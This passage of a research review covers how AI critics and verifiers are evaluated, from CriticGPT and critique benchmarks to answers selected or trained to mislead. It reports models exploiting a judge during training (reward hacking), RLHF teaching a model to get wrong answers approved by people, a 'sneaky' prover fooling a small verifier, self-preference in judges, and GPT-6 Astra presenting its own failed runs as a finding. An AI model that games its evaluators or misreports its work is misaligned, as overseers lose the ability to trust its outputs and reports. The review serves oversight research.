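Selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose a second contractor working alone would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%. If the critic flags 250 answers that include all 60, contractors would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without seeing a critique. If the critic instead flagged answers at random, unaided contractors would mark down 6% of those too, and the remaining 18 points would come entirely from reading the critiques.

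Both the selection of answers and the critiques' influence on the contractors probably contributed. Selection seems to have had some effect, because the team found that starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest made people more likely to confirm a problem. One could separate the two effects by giving the flagged answers to another group of contractors without the critiques.

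Even then, some of the remaining effect could come from contractors believing false complaints. These answers had no planted errors and no list of known flaws to check against, so a false complaint that a contractor accepted would count towards the 24%. Saunders and colleagues could check for this because the people who wrote their misleading summaries had recorded the flaws.

In the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractor didn't think the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The critic may have been wrong or may have raised a minor issue. Either way, a developer who used it to recheck "flawless" data would pay for about four reviews to correct one rating. That could still be worthwhile, since reviewing answers without a critic would take about 17 reviews for each correction. Comparing 24% with 6% is fair for this purpose, because it doesn't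 matter to the developer whether the gain comes from selection or from the critique.

### From more bugs caught to better-trained models

The purpose of this work is to train better models, but the study did not test whether CriticGPT helps do so. McAleese and colleagues say they assumed it. An ideal evaluation would run RLHF twice, once with critics helping the contractors and once without, and compare the code that the two resulting models write, but they thought this too expensive.

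They also gave a reason the assumption could fail. A critic may remove some of people's biases but introduce new ones, and a consistent bias can do more harm in training than random mistakes. If contractors overlook different bugs on different days, their errors partly cancel out. But if a critic always flags a harmless way of writing code, every contractor who trusts it will mark that code down, and the model being trained will learn to avoid it. If the critic always misses one type of bug, as CriticGPT tended to with types that contractors rarely planted, the model may learn that such bugs carry no penalty.

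Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind later ran a version of the missing experiment, with an AI judge in place of human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising even after its accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. When the judge also read a critique arguing that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the answer key instead reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

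This is evidence that a critic can improve the model that comes out of training, and the stability may matter more than the two extra points. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the benefit depended on keeping critiques to 150 words or fewer. In early runs with no limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. The critic was also learning to win while the other model was learning to solve problems, whereas people using CriticGPT are given a finished critic. Human raters may be swayed less by length than this judge was, or swayed by other things.

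## Benchmarks with answer keys and marked errors, 2024 to 2026

Paying contractors to rate critiques, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, is slow and has to be repeated for every new critic. From 2024 on, researchers built benchmarks that need most of the human work only once. They collect answers with known flaws, run a critic on them, and have a program or another language model grade the results. The benchmarks differ mainly in whether they grade the critic's verdict, the place where it locates the error, the separate claims in its critique, or a corrected answer that a model writes with the critique's help.

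### Marking only the verdict

CriticBench (2024) scores only a critic's verdict on whether an answer is correct, and a critic could reach an F1 of 68% by flagging every answer. Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 existing datasets, covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, algorithmic tasks and code, and collected about 3,800 answers from eight models. A program compared each answer with the key. GPT-4 then checked the answers, partly to catch any that reached the right result by faulty reasoning, and people settled the disagreements.

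Lin and colleagues ignored the text of the critiques because human marking is expensive and detailed marking criteria that suit one task may not suit another. They argued that marking with GPT-4 would introduce its errors and biases, and make it impossible to test GPT-4 itself. They also thought that for reasoning tasks, the most important thing about a critique is whether it correctly says that there is an error.

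Verdicts are easy to mark, and nobody has to interpret what the critic meant. But a critic that guesses is right about half the time on this test set, and one that rejects a wrong answer for an invented reason gets full credit. This can inflate scores a lot, as Kong and colleagues found with mathematical proofs.

Verdicts can also depend heavily on the prompt. In CriticBench, 52% of the answers were wrong. Vicuna-13B, an older open model, flagged 22% of all answers as wrong when it gave only a verdict and under 5% when it had to analyse the answer first.

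Lin and colleagues used the verdicts to compare judging with answering. The models judged answers better than they produced them on mathematics and code, but worse on algorithmic tasks such as counting the objects in a list. The algorithmic result would be a problem for Leike and colleagues' 2018 premise that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. But the comparison is rough because it measures judging by F1 and answering by accuracy, which are not on the same scale.

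### Locating the first wrong step

A critic is less likely to be right by luck if it has to say where the error is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built *ProcessBench* (2024) on this idea. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, mostly at competition level. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and the critic has to do the same. Later errors don't count, because it is often unclear whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong one is itself wrong.

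The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the critic correctly identifies the step with the error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A critic with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 72%. A critic that objects to every solution scores 0, because it passes none of the sound ones. CriticBench also calls its score F1, but its version gives credit to a critic that flags everything.

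Guessing also helps less when a critic has to identify the wrong step. A critic that detects an error in a ten-step solution but picks the step at random has a 10% chance of being right. Marking steps also catches errors that checking only the final answer would miss, since a solution can reach the right result despite a wrong step.

The critic can still identify the right step for the wrong reason. If step 4 divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the critic instead reports an arithmetic mistake that isn't there, it still gets full credit for choosing step 4. The method also requires answers that divide into steps and errors that occur in one of them. If an essay omits the main objection to its thesis, the omission has no specific location to mark.

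### Splitting the critique into claims

To check the reasons, someone or something has to read the critique. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, automated this with a method called MetaCritique:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. GPT-4 splits the critic's text and the reference critique into "atomic" claims, each containing a single piece of information.
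3. GPT-4 checks the claims. Precision is the share of the critic's claims that are true. Recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critic's text states or implies.

In their worked example, Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the question is which one. The model under review answered Kevin, which is wrong. The critic, Vicuna-33B, wrote that the answer was correct but the justification was unclear. GPT-4 split this critique into seven claims and judged five of them true, including that Nick is injured and that the explanation should be clearer. The false claims were that the answer was correct and that the justification should focus on Kevin being uninjured. The reference critique had five claims, of which GPT-4 found two in the critic's text. This gives:

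- precision = 5/7 ≈ 0.71
- recall = 2/5 = 0.40
- F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 ≈ 0.51

The paper prints the F1 as 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2 in its own formula.

Even 0.51 seems high for a critique that approves a wrong answer. Scoring only the verdict would count it as a miss. It does well here because every claim counts equally, so true remarks about Nick's injury and the writing outweigh the one mistake that matters. A critique that said only that the answer is wrong and that Nick is right would presumably match two of the five reference claims. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.40, for an F1 of 0.57, which is only slightly higher than the score of the critique that got the verdict wrong.

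GPT-4's reference critique may also be incomplete. A critic's recall is the same whether or not it finds a real flaw that GPT-4 missed. Reporting such a flaw doesn't lower the critic's precision, because MetaCritique checks each claim against the question and the reference answer, not the reference critique. Sun and colleagues say recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where good critiques can make very different suggestions.

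Scores that combine precision and recall, such as F1, can hide large differences between critics. Sun and colleagues had people label the claims in 100 human-written and 200 model-written critiques. The human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, of which 88% were true, and covered 49% of the reference claims. The model critiques averaged 8.1 claims, of which 72% were true, and covered 53% of the reference claims. F1 was similar, at 63% for the human critiques and 61% for the model critiques, but a rater would have read more than two false claims in an average model critique, compared with fewer than one in an average human critique.

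### Marking the repair

Another approach tests whether a critique helps a model fix the answer. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution, which can be checked against the answer key. Nobody has to read the critique. A correct verdict with an invented reason should earn little credit, because it doesn't help the model correct the solution.

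However, a model may produce a good repair despite a bad critique by ignoring the critique and solving the problem afresh. In a similar test in CriticBench, GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly on its own, and 70% of the answers were right after it critiqued and corrected other models' work. These figures from early 2024 are weak evidence of what models can do now, but they suggest that a strong model's repairs could come entirely from its ability to solve the problems.

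A repair test therefore needs a comparison without a critique. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, made this comparison on mathematics and coding tasks, where the answer key or a set of tests could show whether a repair worked. They averaged the results over the models they tested:

| Critique the model received | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Its own | 13.0% |
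| Human-annotated | 43.7% |

The human-annotated critiques added 29 percentage points, while the models' own critiques seem to have been useless or slightly harmful. But GPT-4 drafted the human-annotated critiques with access to the correct answers, and people then revised them, so some may have revealed the answer. A critique that only states the right answer makes repair easy without explaining what went wrong.

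The test also needs correct answers, because a bad critique can lead a model to change them to wrong ones. In CriticBench, 48.4% of the answers were correct initially. After the models critiqued and corrected them, an average of 46.5% were correct, so the models changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, checked their critiques by having a model use them to correct video captions. The model drafted a detailed caption, a trained expert wrote a critique, and the model revised the caption. If the new caption was still wrong, the expert rewrote the critique until the model got it right. This produced about 20,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a corrected caption.

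They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in one of three ways and trained a video model on each version. One test measured how often each trained model scored the corrected caption above the draft, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Critiques used in training | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | "the man is wearing black, not white" | 89.8% |
| Without the fix | "the man is not wearing white" | 67.2% |
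| Incomplete | A necessary correction is missing | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | "the man is wearing blue, not white" | 47.1% |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm, and the model trained on them was no better than chance. This ranking might have been different if Gemini had changed more or less of each critique, since there is no obvious way to make a false statement and an omission equally severe. The experiment also measures what a model learns from thousands of critiques, not whether a particular critique leads to a good repair.

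Removing the correction led to a drop of 23 percentage points, but this would matter less to a rater. Someone who only has to decide whether a caption is accurate needs to know that the man is not wearing white, but not which colour he is wearing. Cen and colleagues criticise Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work for collecting critiques that identify errors but don't correct them. The objection is fair if the critiques are for training a captioning model, but less so if they are for helping people judge output.

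### When a language model grades the critiques

MetaCritique and CriticEval both use GPT-4 to grade the text of critiques, which can be circular. In CriticEval, GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, which people then revised. It also graded each critic from 1 to 10 against these references, whose score was fixed at 8. GPT-4 was the highest-scoring critic, with 7.84 for its critiques of single answers. That ranking may be correct, because GPT-4 also led on the parts of the benchmark that were scored without a model. But if GPT-4 misses an error as a critic, it may also miss it as a grader and give a high mark to a critique that doesn't mention the error.

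Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its marks with people's. Lan and colleagues had three experts score a set of critiques. GPT-4's marks correlated with the human scores at 0.66 when it could see the reference critiques and at 0.47 when it could not. The average for people was 0.79. The references closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 alone and people, so a good part of the grader's reliability came from work people had already done.

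Breaking the task into smaller judgements also helps. In MetaCritique, GPT-4 labelled 85% to 89% of individual claims correctly, about as well as a person who had not done the original labelling. F1 scores based on GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 when GPT-4 gave each critique a single overall mark.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because the people labelled the claims using GPT-4's reference answers and critiques. If GPT-4 left an error out of the reference, both the human and automatic scores missed it, so the correlation stayed high. Sun and colleagues had two postgraduate students rate the references, which averaged more than 6.5 out of 7, but the students could easily have overlooked some of the same errors, as raters tend to.

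A grader whose scores correlate highly with people's can also be biased towards its own developer's models. If it ranked critiques exactly as people do, except that it gave those models' critiques an extra half point, the overall correlation could still be very high, but the wrong critic might come first if the best two were close together. A more direct check is to grade the same critiques again with a model from another developer and see whether the ranking changes.

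People can also repeat the grader's comparison independently. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, so the AI judge was probably not just favouring text like its own. Still, a preference doesn't show how many of a review's complaints are true, and editors who haven't found the errors themselves may be impressed by the same things as the AI judge.

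Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Another covered 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors scored the reviews without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and gave the AI reviews higher marks on five of seven criteria.

### Errors planted in whole papers

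Critics often have to review documents much longer than an exam answer. Finding every natural error in a research paper would take experts a long time, and they would still miss some. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, therefore had models plant errors in 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. They did this in several steps:

1. A program picks out passages that could hold an error, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments.
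2. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites some of them to introduce an error and explains why the new version is wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap with others or break the document's formatting.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removes edits that look like typing mistakes or are not really errors.

A critic got credit for finding an error if one of its comments quoted the altered passage and Gemini judged that the comment described the same error.

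The best results came from GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, an open-source system built by a laboratory in Chicago, not by OpenAI. The system reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so the model can detect conflicts with material many pages earlier. Nguyen and colleagues used 24 of the papers to compare this system with giving GPT-5.5 each whole paper in a single prompt.

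| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local change to a formula | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The running summary helped most with errors that depend on context and hardly at all with changed signs, subscripts and numbers. Different models found different errors, and six models together found 83.3% of the errors, although combining their comments would combine their false alarms too. None of the models used its reasoning mode, so these figures probably understate what the models could do even at the time.

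The benchmark measures recall but not precision, because only an expert could tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage was a false alarm or identified a real error. This favours systems that comment a lot. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found only 26.5% of the planted errors, but it makes just 5 to 10 comments per paper and seems to select them by importance.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the comments aren't just noise. In a separate test on conference papers, whose quality was judged by citations, awards and review scores, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. When Nguyen and colleagues paired a weaker paper with a stronger one, the weaker paper got more comments 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a critic could pass this test and still make many false complaints, as long as it made them equally often about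 weaker and stronger papers.

The errors that models plant are sometimes not real errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 (82.5%) valid, 2 not true errors and 5 ambiguous. If that share held for the whole benchmark, OpenAIReview's recall on valid errors could be between 66% and 87%. The lower figure assumes that the system flagged all the doubtful errors, and the higher one that it flagged none. The doubtful cases were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims. This may partly explain why recall on changes to formulas was so low, since a good critic should ignore a harmless change.

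The audit checks whether the planted errors are real but doesn't check whether they are typical. Models wrote and filtered these errors, so other models may notice them easily, and recall could be lower on the errors that matter to experts. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A similar problem arose in code, where the bugs a model planted on purpose differed from those it introduced by accident.

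Much higher figures appeared in October 2026 in a study of methodological errors in clinical research, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and posted on the medical preprint server medRxiv. The Russian medical journalist Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that the average detection rates of 15 models ranged from 53% to 99%, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate for serious errors, at 99%, while GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of errors and GPT-6 Luna 86%.

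The team used two sets of manuscripts. The first came from an older study in which 607 people reviewed papers with methodological errors. Models might have seen these papers or discussions of them in training, so the team added a second set of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error.

Newer models probably help explain why these rates are so much higher than in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The errors may also be easier to look for, because the 14 types include familiar problems such as biased allocation of patients to groups and missing ethical approval. A critic could go through these like a checklist, but no checklist covers an invalid step in a proof. A model that scores 99% on a fixed set of error types won't necessarily find 99% of the problems in a new paper.

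The grading is another reason for caution about the ranking. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded each review without knowing who had written it, and the top scorer was also a Claude model. The graders only had to decide whether a review mentioned the errors listed in a fixed answer key, which limits how much favouritism could matter. Favouritism could hardly explain the gap between 27% and 99%, but it might affect the gap between 94% and 99%. As in Litvak's test on psychology papers, a high detection rate alone doesn't show how many false complaints came with it.

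### Tasks without an answer key

All these methods need someone to know what is wrong with an answer. As models take on problems that few people can solve, this becomes harder. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose to do without a key and treat an answer as correct if no critic can prove otherwise. They tested this on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2:

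1. Each model writes one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer, which gives 352 questions.
2. The other seven models look for faults in the question and in its author's answer. One successful objection removes the question.
3. The seven models answer the remaining questions. The author of each question either accepts an answer or objects to it, and an objection has to include specific evidence, such as a counterexample or an invalid step.
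4. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on it, and if they are not unanimous, a person decides.

The people who settled disputes had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They ruled only on the disputed claim in each answer. The work took about 90 hours for 2,464 answers, or just over two minutes per answer.

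Marro and colleagues rank the models with a Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. The probability that an answer survives is 1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *θ*)), where *β* is the strength of the answering model and *θ* is the difficulty of the question. An answer has a 50% chance of surviving when the two are equal and a 73% chance when *β* is one unit higher. The resulting ranking was close to the models' rankings in three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

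The method ranks models as answerers but is much less informative about them as critics. If an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error, and without an answer key there is no way to tell which from the result. Marro and colleagues considered scoring each model separately as a critic but gave up the idea for this reason. People can count a critic's false alarms by checking its objections, but they can't count its misses because nobody knows which of the surviving answers are wrong.

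Some missed errors show up as contradictions between surviving answers, meaning those that no one had proved wrong. If two models give incompatible answers to the same well-posed question, at least one must be wrong. Marro and colleagues found such contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low rate among frontier models is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

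Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key. It agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of answers it marked correct ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. Even weak models therefore seem to be good at judging answers they could not have produced. But this test has the same circularity as others graded by models, since GPT-5.4 may miss the same errors as the frontier models.

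Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weaker models to test whether the method might work when people have less expertise than the models they judge. The ranking hardly changed, even when GPT-3.5 decided the disputes. The eight models being ranked differed so much in ability that a judge could make quite a few mistakes without changing their order, so a group of closely matched models would be a harder test.

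Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a counterexample of a few lines can refute a fifty-page proof. Other errors are harder to demonstrate. For example, a judge may have to read a whole document to confirm that its summary leaves out something important, and two judges may still disagree about whether the omission matters.

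## Testing critics against answers made to mislead, 2024 to 2026

Researchers usually measure a critic's recall on wrong answers that nobody selected to get past it. Even weak critics can do well on such answers, as Marro and colleagues found. In practice, a developer may sample many answers and keep one that passes review, or train a model on the reviewers' verdicts. Both practices favour wrong answers that reviewers miss. The misleading summaries of 2022 and the bugs screened against CriticGPT were harder than average, but their difficulty was fixed. From 2024 on, researchers also studied answers that training had made convincing.

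### Many attempts against one critic

Suppose a critic misses 10% of wrong answers, and a model makes N wrong attempts at a question. If the misses are independent, the critic catches all N with probability 0.9^N, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.9^N. This is 10% for one attempt, 57% for 8 and 97% for 32. A system that keeps trying until an answer passes will almost always get a wrong one accepted, even though the critic's recall on each attempt is still 90%.

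The result changes if the misses cluster on certain questions. Each critic below misses 10% of wrong answers on average.

| What the critic misses | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of wrong answers to every question | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| Half of the wrong answers to one question in five | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Every wrong answer to one question in ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A test with one wrong answer per question can't distinguish critics whose errors on different answers to the same question are independent from critics whose errors are correlated. Researchers often assume independence. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) lists four earlier analyses of training with imperfect verifiers (models or programs that judge answers) that all make this assumption. It also cites a study of 307,420 verdicts in which mistakes clustered around spacing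 and punctuation, which makes the assumption doubtful.

When a critic's misses cluster on particular wrong answers, repeated attempts do less damage, but repeated checks also help less. A critic that misses a random 10% of wrong answers on each reading lets 1% through after two checks, while one that always misses the same 10% still lets 10% through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by giving each wrong answer its own probability of being accepted. The same mathematics applies to one critic run several times and to several critics with the same blind spots.

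Real models get some attempts right, but this helps less than one might expect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a small model attempt each of a set of grade-school maths problems 32 times, then had a verifier pick one attempt per problem. The experimenters flipped some of the verifier's verdicts to imitate an unreliable verifier.

| Method | Final answers that were right |
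|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 20.9% |
| Most common of the 32 answers | 45.5% |
| Verifier with no verdicts flipped | 77.2% |
| 10% flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |

With 10% of its verdicts flipped, the verifier had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but almost half of the answers it picked were wrong. This is the base-rate problem again. If 2 of the 32 attempts are right, about 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones will pass, so a random pick from those that pass is more likely to be wrong. For 22.8% of the problems, all 32 attempts were wrong, so the only correct response was to reject them all. With 30% of its verdicts flipped, the verifier did much worse than taking the most common answer.

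Training adds to the problem because the model can learn which errors pass. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, of which 90 contain arithmetic slips and 10 misread the question. A critic that catches every slip and no misreading has a recall of 90%. If training on its verdicts cuts the slips to 5 and leaves the 10 misreadings, recall drops to 33%, but 10 wrong answers still pass. If the model also learns that confident misreadings earn rewards and produces 40 of them, recall drops to 11% and 40 wrong answers pass. Recall can therefore fall because training removed errors the critic catches or because the model learned to make more of the errors it misses. Distinguishing the two also requires the number of wrong answers that pass.

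### When training rewards approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program for a competition-style problem that came with a set of tests. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, small even then.

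Nobody rated answers during the training itself. Wen and colleagues used automatic stand-ins for human approval:

- a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions;
- a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers;
- for programs, a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

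Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. To measure how often people approved wrong answers, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

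| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the reward model based on judgements of arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of all its answers, which is worse than guessing. People put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and tested them more. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the effect.

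Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF would do the same. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages averaging about 5,000, and the reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information to score correctness, so training could only teach the model to sound convincing. When the three researchers repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward.

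They did not repeat the study with people, and they tested only one of the three rewards. The programming experiment was less affected, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen's group replied that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that a reward model without the passage resembles raters who have no time to read it. That describes some rating work fairly, but the paper didn't mention either restriction and presented its setup as standard practice. The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore a poor guide to what well-run training would do.

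The dispute matters less for testing critics, because the people in the study approved more of the wrong answers however those answers came about, and a critic meant to protect raters should be able to catch them. Wen and colleagues didn't test a critic, but they said that most work on helping human evaluators had not measured performance on misleading errors, and named Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

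### A prover against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to produce convincing wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems, then trained a verifier on the results. The verifier was a small model that scored solutions but wrote no critiques. The larger model, called the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were right when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one.

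In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as right ones. They also attacked the verifiers with three kinds of separately trained provers, two of which used rewards different from the one in the main training. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last rounds.

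The wrong solutions also became subtler. When GPT-4 rated each piece of a solution for soundness, the average score rose in later rounds, but the worst piece still scored very low. A stronger model could evidently still find the flaw, so another verifier may reject a solution that the first one accepts.

The evidence from human judges is mixed. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each of the helpful prover's solutions, some right and some wrong, and gave almost 16,000 judgements. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the untrained prover, which had solved fewer problems. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, it solved even more problems, but contractors found its solutions much harder to judge. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*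 (2026) reports avoiding this trade-off by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

The claim that people were fooled more often by the sneaky solutions rests on an earlier pilot with ten contractors. Their accuracy declined over the rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, though practice can't, since it should have made the contractors better. Wen and colleagues' findings make the result plausible, but the pilot is too weak to show that whatever fools a small verifier also fools people.

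### Critics that share the writer's blind spots

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but suspected that a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. Developers who use the same model to write and criticise answers may have this problem too.

Choosing a critic from another developer may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how different models judge whether claims are true, using their stated verdicts and probes that read their internal activations. When the better of two probes was wrong, the other made the same mistake in three-fifths to two-thirds of cases. Errors in the stated verdicts were similarly correlated. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the overlap, though the comparison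 is slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average.

A writer and a critic can also share a mistake because they read the same misleading instructions. *Verification Trap* (2026) added false premises to programming problems, such as a statement that a list is sorted when it may not be. Models that wrote tests for the resulting programs included fewer unsorted lists, the inputs that would have exposed the error. Using the tests to choose a program still worked better than taking the model's first one, but the tests were no longer an independent check.

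Self-preference is a related problem in which a model rates its own output too highly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November report by the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the previous month, suggests how this could happen. In the pilot experiment it describes, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If the same model reviewed that report as a critic, it might well repeat the mistake.

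A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each model's score for its own answers with a trusted judgement of their quality. Even when a model prefers its own worse answer, the reason may only be that the question is hard to judge. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that baseline as self-preference. Epoch's finding shows that the models were poor judges of their own work, but without such a baseline it doesn't show that they favoured the work because it was theirs.

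Medical questions give clearer evidence of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer, and showed about the same bias towards answers from its own family. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges knew who had written each answer than when the names were hidden. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could worsen it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). But the effect varies with the material. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

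Most of these studies measure rankings or scores, while a rater needs to know whether a critic misses more errors in its own model's answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on medical questions about images. It uses only wrong answers, hides which model wrote them, and adjusts for verifiers that accept almost anything and for models whose errors are generally hard to spot. Even a moderate difference would matter when a critic is used to select among several answers. If a critic misses 10% of other models' wrong answers and 20% of its own model's, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight independent wrong answers is 57% for another model and 83% for its own.

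### Measuring recall as the pressure rises

These results suggest a test that reports a curve instead of a single recall figure:

1. Choose questions with an answer key, and collect many right and wrong answers to each from the models that the critic will review.
2. For each question, keep the most convincing wrong answer out of 1, then out of 8, then out of 32. For still more pressure, train a model to win approval.
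3. Check against the key that the selected answers really are wrong.
4. Plot the critic's recall at each level of pressure.
5. Select right answers in the same way and measure the false-alarm rate on them.
6. Retrain the critic on some of the misleading answers and repeat the test with new ones, including answers from sources left out of the training.

If answers are selected using the critic's own score, the curve shows the worst case. Suppose the critic has 90% recall on unselected answers. If its misses are independent, recall would fall to 3% at N = 32. If it misses half of the wrong answers to one question in five and none of the others, recall would level off at 80%. If people or another model select the answers, the curve shows whether answers that convince them also get past this critic, which is closer to what raters need to know.

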